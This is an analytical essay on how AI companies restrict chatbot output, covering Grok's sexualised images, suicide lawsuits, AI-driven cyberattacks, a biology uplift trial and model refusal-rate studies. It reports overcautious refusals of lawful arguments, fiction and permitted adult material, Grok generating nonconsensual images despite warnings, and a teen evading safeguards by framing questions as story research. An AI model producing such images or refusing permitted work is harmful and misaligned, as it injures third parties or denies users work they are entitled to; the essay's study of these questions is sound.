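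Several groups estimated how many of these were sexual. The New York Times (Conger and colleagues) ran 525,000 images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 65% in a random sample of 20,000, but it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 43% of the images therefore appeared to show women in minimal attire, which is close to the newspaper's figure.

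The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Chance alone could move a count of 101 by about a fifth in either direction, so the total might have been as low as 19,000 or as high as 28,000. All these figures count images rather than people who objected, and some users presumably asked for pictures of themselves. Even so, no plausible correction would bring the number of victims close to zero.

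One of them is Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who had criticised Musk and Grok. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), users made sexualised images of her, including a video in which someone drugs her in preparation for a sexual assault. She is suing SpaceXSI, which says that it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video, that the remaining ones were too obviously artificial to invade her privacy, and that it did not decide what users typed. Asato says the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic details.

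That dispute is about who is responsible. The harm itself took three steps: a user typed a request, Grok made the picture, and Grok's account published it. Lawfare explains that a person could also be notified of each new response, so the harassment kept arriving. The picture did harm without anyone acting on it, whereas most dangerous text does harm only if someone reads it and acts on it.

The company's own restrictions provide evidence on the last test. On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules did not cover Grok's separate app and website. In early February, Reuters found that Grok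 was still producing sexualised images of people even when users warned that the subjects had not consented.

A determined person could have used another tool. A forum called Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. But most of Grok's users were probably not that determined. They joined in after a famous man had made it look like a joke, on a site where they already had an account. Even a weak barrier can stop many people like that, and this one restricts art very little. A satirist might be unable to generate a picture of a politician in a bikini, but could still draw one.

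### Deaths after long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, they claim that the chatbot became his closest confidant, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's response that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

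Even if both accounts are accurate, the cause could still be in doubt. The court has to consider what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently, which a chat log can't show. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims like these will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

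More cases will not settle the question by themselves. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* about two dozen lawsuits in July alleging that ChatGPT had led people to suicide or other self-harm, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three new suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. AEI points out that many law firms are building practices around such cases, so the count depends partly on how hard lawyers look for clients.

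Anastasopoulos and colleagues cite these reports and lawsuits as proof that unsafe behaviour by language models is "not merely hypothetical". If the transcripts in the complaints are accurate, the replies were unsafe, but that doesn't prove they caused the deaths.

A chatbot's effect on suicide is hard to see. The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so if a chatbot had a billion users with that average rate, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have talked to it about how they felt, so their families would find distressing conversations whether or not it had contributed to the deaths. If the chatbot raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 900 deaths a year, and nobody could tell which ones they were. It could also be lowering the rate. A company could learn more by introducing a new safeguard for a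 randomly chosen half of its users first and comparing deaths in the two halves, but it would need death records, which it does not have.

Whether blocking would have helped depends on which text the company blocked. A filter can stop a chatbot from giving information about suicide methods, and that seems worth doing whatever the courts decide. It would not address the parents' wider complaint about a relationship that grew over months. A sentence such as "I'm here for you" would pass any review, and a lonely person who reads it every night may stop talking to anyone else. Refusing to discuss suicide at all could be worse, because it would turn away people who have told nobody else.

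Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that Raine had got past some of the safeguards by presenting his questions as research for a story. If a company responded by refusing everything to do with suicide in fiction, its chatbot could not discuss the endings of *Anna Karenina* or *Romeo and Juliet*. A rule against only usable details about suicide methods would restrict novelists much less.

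### GPT-2 and the flood that came later

A harm that fails all four tests today may pass them in a few years. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It first released a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

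The delay probably prevented little. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates trained and published their own copy of the full model. Some researchers had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the uneventful release seemed to support them. OpenAI's defenders said the staged release gave people time to study the model, and that a company should practise such caution before it has something really dangerous to release.

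The misuse came later, with better models. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting submissions because so many people were sending in stories written by chatbots. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models to write articles and comments, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience from it. OpenAI had roughly predicted the kinds of misuse but expected them several years too early. The lack of misuse in November 2019 was good evidence about GPT-2 but did not reliably indicate how people would use its successors.

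### Cyberattacks: from forecast to report

Official forecasts of AI-aided cyberattacks came true faster. In January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the following two years. In a later forecast, the NCSC said that by 2027, AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in systems whose owners had not installed the fixes.

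On 3 November 2026, a big rise in cyberattacks was still a prediction. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the agency had observed the rise since September, so it had already begun while experts were still predicting it. Victims take time to notice and report a break-in, and officials take time to see a pattern.

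The forecasters were less accurate about the details. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with deceiving people, for example by writing convincing phishing emails, and to give them little or no help moving through a network once inside. It had assumed there would be no major breakthrough. The attacks of late 2026 use software in which a language model runs much of the break-in. Security professionals use the same kind of software to test their clients' defences.

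The best-known program is Artex. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an alert in which the FBI says some attackers using it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, criminals used it to take personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another group broke into a backup service and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. These attacks have victims, and investigators have traced them to a particular tool, though they have traced fewer of them to a person. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that when the FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December, it did not identify those responsible or announce any arrests.

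The last test is the hardest one for these attacks. The NCSC says that attackers pair these programs with cheap open models or with access that resellers obtained illegally. A filter run by OpenAI or Anthropic can affect the resold access, but not a model running on the attacker's own computer. The developer of Artex withdrew the program in October, but other people's copies and a commercial version kept spreading. Similarly, a copy of GPT-2 appeared while OpenAI was withholding the model.

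The NCSC says that organisations could prevent nearly everything it has seen by following good security practice, since none of the weaknesses are new. This remedy doesn't involve restricting text, and its availability strengthens the objection to filters that keep defenders from testing their own repairs. Filters still have some use, because many organisations will not install their updates promptly.

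### What 153 novices could do in a laboratory

Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to a chatbot, but researchers can test some of the steps an attacker would need. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory. Their tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

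The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots blocked. Participants received no instructions, so they had to find out what to do and then pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), a difference far too small to mean anything. The chatbot group did somewhat better at growing cells, with a success rate of 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks,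 the people with chatbots came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The chatbot group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

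A real attacker would face problems that the trial left out. The participants had a stocked, working laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, or some training. The scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026 were not novices, and a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

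The study's largest gap is that it doesn't cover later models, and the companies have since replaced the ones it tested. In 2025 the chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which held participants back at the second core task. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer such errors. A better model might remove the main obstacle if it was bad sequences, but might make little difference if it was participants' poor manual skill. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

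Because the classifiers were off, the trial also gives a rough idea of how much a filter could have prevented. If chatbots made success 1.4 times as likely, a perfect filter would have cut successes by about 30%. The reduction would have been about 62% at the top of the plausible range, and zero if the chatbots gave no help.

### When someone else has to act

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. He applied this harm principle to opinions by considering the circumstances in which they were expressed, not just their wording. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, he wrote, but someone who shouts the same words to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, where harm is close and likely, may deserve punishment.

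Mill also thought that banning poisons would be right if people bought them only to commit murder. But people also buy them for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would hurt those buyers, so he preferred to have the seller record the buyer's name and address, the amount and the stated purpose. This is similar to the programmes that give verified scientists looser filters. Mill's principle is about coercion, so it doesn't oblige a company to sell its services to everyone, but it is still useful for judging whether a restriction has a good reason.

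In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appear to show children, including computer-made images produced without photographing a child. The government argued that such images might encourage some viewers to abuse children. The Court called this link "contingent and indirect" because the harm depended on what some unknown person might later decide to do. It distinguished these images from photographs of real abuse, where making the picture is itself the crime. Nobody had challenged the part of the law that covered altered photographs of identifiable children, and the Court remarked that such pictures affect the interests of real children.

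By that reasoning, Grok's pictures of real people are direct harms, while a blackmail scene in a novel is at most an indirect one, since it might give a reader an idea. Instructions for a weapon are harder to classify. They also do nothing until somebody uses them, but they could enable someone who has already decided to act, whereas the government in *Ashcroft* was worried about images that might tempt people. A small chance of enabling an attack may matter more than a large chance that a thriller puts a reader in a bad mood.

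### Compared with what?

A system's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Hong and colleagues measured this, because their comparison group had Google and YouTube. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers should assess the marginal risk of models that anyone can download. They found that existing research was not good enough to do this for most kinds of misuse.

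The comparison is a useful corrective, since a chatbot that explains how a lock works adds nothing to a public library. But a tool can add risk without adding a new capability, by letting an attacker try many more targets with the same skills. The NCSC says of the tools in the recent cyberattacks, in almost those words, that they add no new capability, then lists speed, low cost and the ability to keep trying indefinitely as things they do add.

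Whether a harm can be seen also depends on what each new model is compared with. Suppose that each model makes some crime 20% easier than the last one did, and that each company compares its model only with its predecessor. Every release looks acceptable, but after ten of them the crime is about six times as easy (1.2^10). Companies would see this increase if they compared their models with life before chatbots.

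A similar problem arises between companies. If ten companies' chatbots all give the same dangerous answer, each company can truthfully say that its own marginal risk is zero, because a user it refused could ask any of the other nine. The scientist working on a Lassa fever vaccine raised the same point as an objection to refusals. Together, the ten chatbots may still add a great deal of risk. That risk can therefore justify a rule covering all the companies, even if it gives each one little reason to refuse alone.

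### Caution has its own risks

People who want to restrict a technology before it has done harm often appeal to the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require the makers of a technology to prove it safe first.

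The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. Applied to chatbots, it would forbid a company to release one that can discuss viruses, because someone might use it to make a virus. It would also forbid the company to block the subject, because that might delay a vaccine. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give an answer only because people tend to notice vivid risks and overlook others. People can picture a bioterrorist much more easily than a patient who dies because a discovery came two years late.

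Sunstein still thought that when one outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can sensibly estimate its likelihood, it could be reasonable to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, as long as people also consider what they would give up. This reasoning could apply to an engineered pandemic, but it does not support the filters that frustrated the comedians, because an offensive joke is not a catastrophe. Even for pandemics it does not settle the question, because the worst case for a very strict filter might be a natural pandemic in a world with fewer vaccines.

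### When a restriction pays for itself

Arithmetic can't settle these arguments, but it does show what they depend on. Suppose that a restriction on biology questions costs $5 million a year in lost work. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage, and suppose that the restriction halves it. The restriction then prevents an average loss of

$$\tfrac12\times p\times \$10\text{ billion}=p\times\$5\text{ billion}$$

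each year. It pays for itself only if this is more than $5 million, which means that *p* must exceed one in a thousand.

| Yearly chance of the attack | Average loss prevented | Gain after the $5 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50 million | $45 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | $0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 million | −$4.5 million |

More generally, if the restriction costs *C*, the damage is *L*, and the restriction removes a fraction *f* of the chance, it pays when

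$$p>\frac{C}{fL}$$

All three of the other numbers are uncertain too. Halving *p* implies that chatbots double the risk, which is within the range that Hong and colleagues found plausible, but that range also includes no change in risk. If attackers could easily switch to downloadable models, the restriction might remove only 5% of the chance, and *p* would then have to exceed one in a hundred to justify the restriction. The threshold would be the same if the restriction still halved *p* but cost $50 million. The cost is uncertain partly because nobody has counted the discoveries that filters delay.

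The value of *p* is the biggest problem, because years without an attack are such weak evidence about it. If the true chance were one in a hundred each year, ten years would still pass without an attack about 90% of the time. If it were one in a thousand, the figure would be 99%. A decade without an attack is therefore nearly as likely under an estimate that strongly favours the restriction as under one that makes it barely worthwhile. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a thousand, from a lack of attacks alone, would take about 3,000 years, with the technology staying the same throughout.

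Disagreement between experts also matters. Suppose a company is 90% sure that *p* is one in 10,000 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in 50. Weighting each estimate by its likelihood gives an average of about one in 480. The restriction therefore pays for itself on average, preventing a loss of about $10.5 million a year, even though the company thinks it is probably a waste of money. It would stop paying for itself if the chance of the higher estimate fell below about 4.5%, and no one can know whether the right figure is 4% or 5%.

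This uncertainty is a reason to prefer cheap restrictions. A restriction that covers only a few dangerous techniques and costs $100,000 a year would be worth its cost at a probability of one in 50,000, if it were equally effective. A filter that blocks every mention of cancer would need a much stronger justification.

The calculation was unnecessary for Grok because millions of images had already appeared. Nobody had to guess at *p*, and the company could see the number fall when it changed the rules.

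### How much evidence is enough?

Some people want governments to restrict AI only on strong evidence of harm, which supporters call evidence-based policy. Their case is reasonable, because a restriction immediately burdens people who have done nothing wrong, and predictions can be off by years, as OpenAI's were with GPT-2. A rule designed for an imagined attack may also work poorly against the real one. In 2024, for example, a government that planned around the NCSC's forecast would have concentrated on phishing.

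Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads to some risks being systematically neglected. Evidence arrives early for frequent, visible harms, such as sexual images on a public website. For a rare catastrophe, the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself, so waiting for such evidence amounts to deciding not to act. Casper and colleagues add that industries have previously used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, citing tobacco in about 1965 and fossil fuels in about 1985.

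The comparison with tobacco is only partly convincing. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so the companies were dismissing strong evidence. The evidence that chatbots help people make biological weapons is thin, and someone who says so may be right. Tobacco is a better precedent for the problem of an industry controlling much of the research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the state governor's request, says that suppressing independent research on tobacco limited consumers' choices and led to expensive lawsuits. AI companies similarly hold the chat logs that could show how often people seek dangerous help and whether refusals stop them.

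The same document proposes that evidence should include modelling, simulations, tests in which people deliberately attack a system, and historical experience, as well as harms that have already happened. This is sensible, but these kinds of evidence are not equally good. In a companion study to the laboratory trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with chatbots would complete the core tasks, and 12% of those without. A policy based on that forecast would have assumed that chatbots more than doubled a novice's chances. The actual figures were about 5% and 7%.

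Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to help people find and study the risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so. The expected-loss example supports this conclusion. If the company that gives the alarming estimate of *p* a 10% chance restricts its chatbot without learning more, it gains about $5.5 million a year on average. If it could find out which estimate was right, it would restrict only when the alarming one was true, and its average gain would rise to $9.5 million. Knowing the answer is therefore worth about $4 million a year to this one company. A larger version of the laboratory experiment, with current models and some trained biologists among the participants, would narrow the range, though no trial could provide certainty.

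## How have AI companies and their critics argued over restrictions?

AI companies have to write their rules without perfect evidence, and some critics find those rules too strict while others find them too loose. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe complain that petty filters make their cause look silly. Free-speech advocates object that filters keep people from making lawful arguments. Child-safety groups think the companies still allow too much.

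### Safety theater

In 2022, an essay posted on forums about AI risk called the visible filters on chatbots and image generators "safety theater". The name comes from "hygiene theater", the showy cleaning that many businesses did during the Covid pandemic, though it did little to stop an airborne virus.

The essay argues that companies block nudity, gore and swearing mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits and bad publicity. A company that thought a model was dangerous wouldn't release it, since someone would copy it without the filter within months. The essay also argues that calling these blocks "AI safety" is harmful, because people annoyed by a prudish image generator decide that safety researchers are censors and stop listening when they warn about something that could kill people.

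The essay also complains that a filter hides a model's bad outputs without changing the model. People may then think the model is safer than it is, and outsiders don't see its worst faults.

The essay offered thin evidence that silly refusals damage trust in AI safety researchers, citing only a few hostile Twitter posts. One reader pointed out that none of the posts had reached 1,000 likes, and another claimed he could find two posts arguing the opposite for each one cited. A survey could test the claim properly by showing silly refusals to half the participants, then asking everyone how much they trust the researchers.

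Other readers defended the filters. One mentioned that people had tricked a bot built on GPT-3 into making violent threats. Another pointed out that a fake photograph can hurt the person in it, who is neither the user nor the company. The Grok images later hurt people badly in this way. A third reader suggested that teaching a model not to draw pornography might help researchers learn to control models in general. Someone replied that researchers could do this work without imposing the results on users.

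The essay advised companies to restrict models in ways people don't notice, for example by leaving sexual material out of the training data, because people resent such restrictions less than refusals. One reader called this unethical and wanted any censorship to be blatant, so that people would know when a company was withholding something. That reader had the better argument, and Anthropic eventually apologised for hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards.

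More sensibly, the essay also advised companies to admit when a rule is there to protect them. OpenAI partly does this in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" as a goal, alongside preventing serious harm to people.

Part of the quarrel is about the word "safety". Social media companies had long used "trust and safety" for removing content such as pornography and racist abuse. Technical AI safety researchers use "safety" to mean making sure that very capable systems do what people intend. Chatbot companies do both kinds of work and often call both "safety". One reader suggested calling the technical work "security", but another objected that this implies an outside attacker.

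A new name would probably help less now than in 2022. The essay assumed that the annoying filters were the ones that blocked rude or embarrassing material, but the filters that annoy scientists in 2026 are mostly meant to prevent biological weapons and cyberattacks. An immunologist whose question about cancer triggers a biosecurity filter may still think less of safety work, even though that filter is meant to prevent serious harm. Reducing false positives would improve the reputation of safety work more than renaming it would.

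### Will a chatbot argue for anything lawful?

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, measured how often chatbots refuse to argue a lawful case. For *That Violates My Policies*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave the same 64 prompts to eight models in August and September 2025. The prompts covered contested subjects, such as whether transgender athletes should compete in professional women's tournaments, whether Covid leaked from a Chinese laboratory, and whether Russia or Ukraine is responsible for their war.

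The researchers asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 of the prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined or contradicted the request, but not if it fulfilled the request and added counterarguments. The last column gives results from a smaller test in February 2024 of earlier models from three of the companies.

| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All accepted | All accepted, 2024 |
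|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | not tested |

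GPT-5 and DeepSeek have the same total, but GPT-5 refused only posts. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen were the only models that refused to give arguments, and they did so only on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or Taiwan.

There is a case for treating posts more cautiously, because someone running hundreds of fake accounts needs hundreds of finished posts, while a student usually needs the arguments. Honest campaigners need posts too, but the refusals are only a small inconvenience to them, since anyone can turn a list of arguments into one post in a few minutes. The refusals would be more of a nuisance to someone who wanted a thousand posts, though that person could use Grok instead.

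Google and Anthropic roughly doubled their models' acceptance rates in 18 months. The researchers added prompts between the two tests, so the tests are not identical. However, judging by the percentages, a little over a third of the prompts asked for arguments in both years, so a change in that share can't explain the improvement. Small differences between models are less meaningful, such as GPT-5 accepting four more prompts than Claude, because the researchers tried each prompt only once per model, in English.

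Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also ranked the companies' "free-speech culture" with a 66-point questionnaire, in which the prompts counted for 16 points. Grok came first with 65%, and Qwen came last with 22%. Mistral accepted 95% of the prompts but came sixth, because it disclosed little about its training and made no explicit commitment to free speech. Grok got 11 of the 16 points available for terms and policies, largely because xAI had no rules on hate speech or disinformation for the researchers to criticise. No other model got more than 7.

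A few months later, Grok's account posted millions of sexualised images. The ranking could not have predicted this, because the researchers looked only at text and deliberately left out prompts for anything illegal. The prompt test therefore measured the downside of refusing but not the benefit, so a model with no safeguards would have got a perfect score.

The researchers accept that companies need some safeguards, which they call "natural and necessary", but they object to vague ones. They judged the companies' rules by Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires a restriction on speech to be clearly written, to serve a legitimate aim such as protecting public health or other people's rights, and to be no broader than necessary. The treaty does not bind companies, as the researchers acknowledge, but Article 19 is a reasonable test of whether a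 user can work out what a rule forbids.

The rules did badly by that test. Only Mistral specified exactly which groups its hate-speech rule protected, and no company with a disinformation rule fully explained what harm the rule was meant to prevent. DeepSeek banned "offensive" and "vulgar" content, which would cover much stand-up comedy.

### What a company can foresee

Companies reply that they are responsible for what they can reasonably foresee people doing with their products. OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it describes minimising harm as respecting firm boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This seems right in a clear case. If a user describes following a woman home and then asks for a letter to leave on her doorstep, the company should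 not need a court case to foresee that the user might harm her.

In less clear cases, asking whether a company could foresee misuse is too weak a test, because a popular chatbot has so many users that the company could foresee almost any misuse of almost any sentence. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so something that one user in a million does in a week would happen about 700 times a week. The company also has to ask how bad the misuse would be and whether refusing would prevent it.

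Companies can also reply that a chatbot is their product and they may choose what it says, much as a publisher may turn down a novel. Even Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues agree for narrow products, such as a bank's chatbot, which can decline to discuss Taiwan because people use it to ask about their accounts.

General-purpose chatbots are different, they argue, because people use them to find information and to write. An author whose novel is rejected by a publisher still has the novel, but a chatbot that declines to help with a chapter affects an unfinished book that nobody else has seen. A few companies make that choice for hundreds of millions of people. This is a good reason for companies to publish their rules and keep them narrow, though it doesn't show that they have to write whatever users ask for.

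### One dark story under four sets of rules

The companies' written rules suggest how each chatbot should respond when a writer asks for a short story that includes one gory death and is narrated by a nurse who poisons her patients.

OpenAI has loosened its rules. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the first Model Spec, from 2024, which told models not to produce content unsuitable for a professional setting, including erotica and "extreme gore". Mowshowitz writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version classed both as sensitive content, which a model may produce in appropriate contexts. That version restricted dangerous information and still prohibited sexual content involving minors in every context. A short story is an appropriate context for some gore, so ChatGPT should write this one but leave out any dose that would work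 in reality.

The October 2026 update probably doesn't change this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised its guidance around underlying values so that models could use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new and old texts "philosophically and practically similar". He mainly criticised the new examples, many of which have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. A request for a frightening murderous nurse is easy to judge, but it becomes harder if the writer wants her methods to convince a pharmacist.

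Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train Claude, relies more on judgment. It says that in most cases "failing to be helpful is costly", though sometimes worth it, and lists refusing to engage with fiction as a failing of overcautious models. Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. If a thousand people asked for the nurse's story, nearly all would want a story, and the rest would learn nothing useful from it. If they asked for the exact drug and dose, a single murderer among them might justify leaving those details out.

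Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected Google's and xAI's rules in mid-2025. Google told users not to engage in "sexually explicit, violent, hateful, or harmful activities", but said it might make exceptions for artistic and other reasons. The rule doesn't specify whether writing a violent story is a violent activity, or who decides what counts as art. xAI warned users that its service might respond to some requests with "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence". It also asked them to "respect guardrails", but didn't specify the guardrails there.

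| Company | Likely response to the story | If the writer asks for a working dose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Writes it, because fiction is a suitable context for some gore | Leaves out the dose |
| Anthropic | Writes it, because refusing has a cost and the risk is tiny | Probably leaves out the dose |
| Google | Probably writes it, under the exception for art | Probably leaves out the dose |
| xAI | Writes it | Unclear from the terms |

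The rules treat the story more similarly than their wording suggests. They differ mainly in how well a writer could predict the answer. OpenAI's categories are the easiest to apply in advance. Anthropic's approach should handle unusual requests better, but its decisions are harder to predict.

Written rules are also an imperfect guide to what a chatbot does. Fable 5 refused harmless game plots, although Anthropic's constitution warns against refusing fiction. ChatGPT would probably also decline to tell the nurse's story in Stephen King's style, and the writer might learn of that restriction only when the request is refused.

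### Erotica for verified adults

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* quotes him explaining that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He said the company now had better tools for dealing with those problems and could relax the rules.

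Altman also said he wanted to "treat adult users like adults". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, contrasted this principle with the scrutiny OpenAI faced over its chatbot's effects on users. The next day Altman added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". His position is close to Mill's harm principle. An adult who reads an erotic story alone harms nobody else, and novelists have written sex scenes for centuries.

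Critics suspected that OpenAI simply wanted money. O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, quotes one who thought that the company was earning little from subscriptions and that erotica would "bring them quick money". Five months later, OpenAI dropped the plan, and it seems to have done so partly for financial reasons. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the feature would have done little for OpenAI's business and was too risky. Both views could have been honest at the time, but a company that expected quick money would not normally have given up so easily.

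OpenAI postponed the December launch to early 2026, then dropped its target date. In March, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that the company had put the plan on hold indefinitely. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, opponents feared that a sexual chatbot would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose children to sexual content.

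Only the second of these objections is about age. Age verification does not stop a lonely 40-year-old from becoming attached to a chatbot. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Studying the effects first is sensible, but the company had already announced the launch.

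The delay frustrated some users. In *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, people complain that ChatGPT refuses adult material that the written policy allows. One participant asked ChatGPT about the December plan, and it answered that it would never allow explicit content. A model is a poor source for its maker's plans, but the confusion is understandable because the chief executive's statements, the written policy and ChatGPT's behavior all differ.

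In September 2026, nearly a year after the announcement, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and that the adult-content option had no launch date.

### What age checks trade away

OpenAI went ahead with the age checks but not the erotica. In December 2025, its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* set out principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in January the company began using software to estimate users' ages. On 18 August 2026, it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

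An age check lets a company have two permissible sets of sentences instead of one. Without it, the company has to choose between limiting a 50-year-old crime writer to what suits a 13-year-old and letting the 13-year-old read what suits the crime writer. But an age check requires the company to sort people by age, and it sometimes mistakes adults for minors or minors for adults.

Suppose that a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18, and that its age estimator is right 95% of the time for both minors and adults. It would treat 5,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors. The company could move the threshold to miss only 1,000 minors, but under the same bell-curve assumption as for filters, it would then treat about 150,000 adults as minors, or one adult in six. In general, the fewer minors a company is willing to miss, the more adults it has to ask for proof of age.

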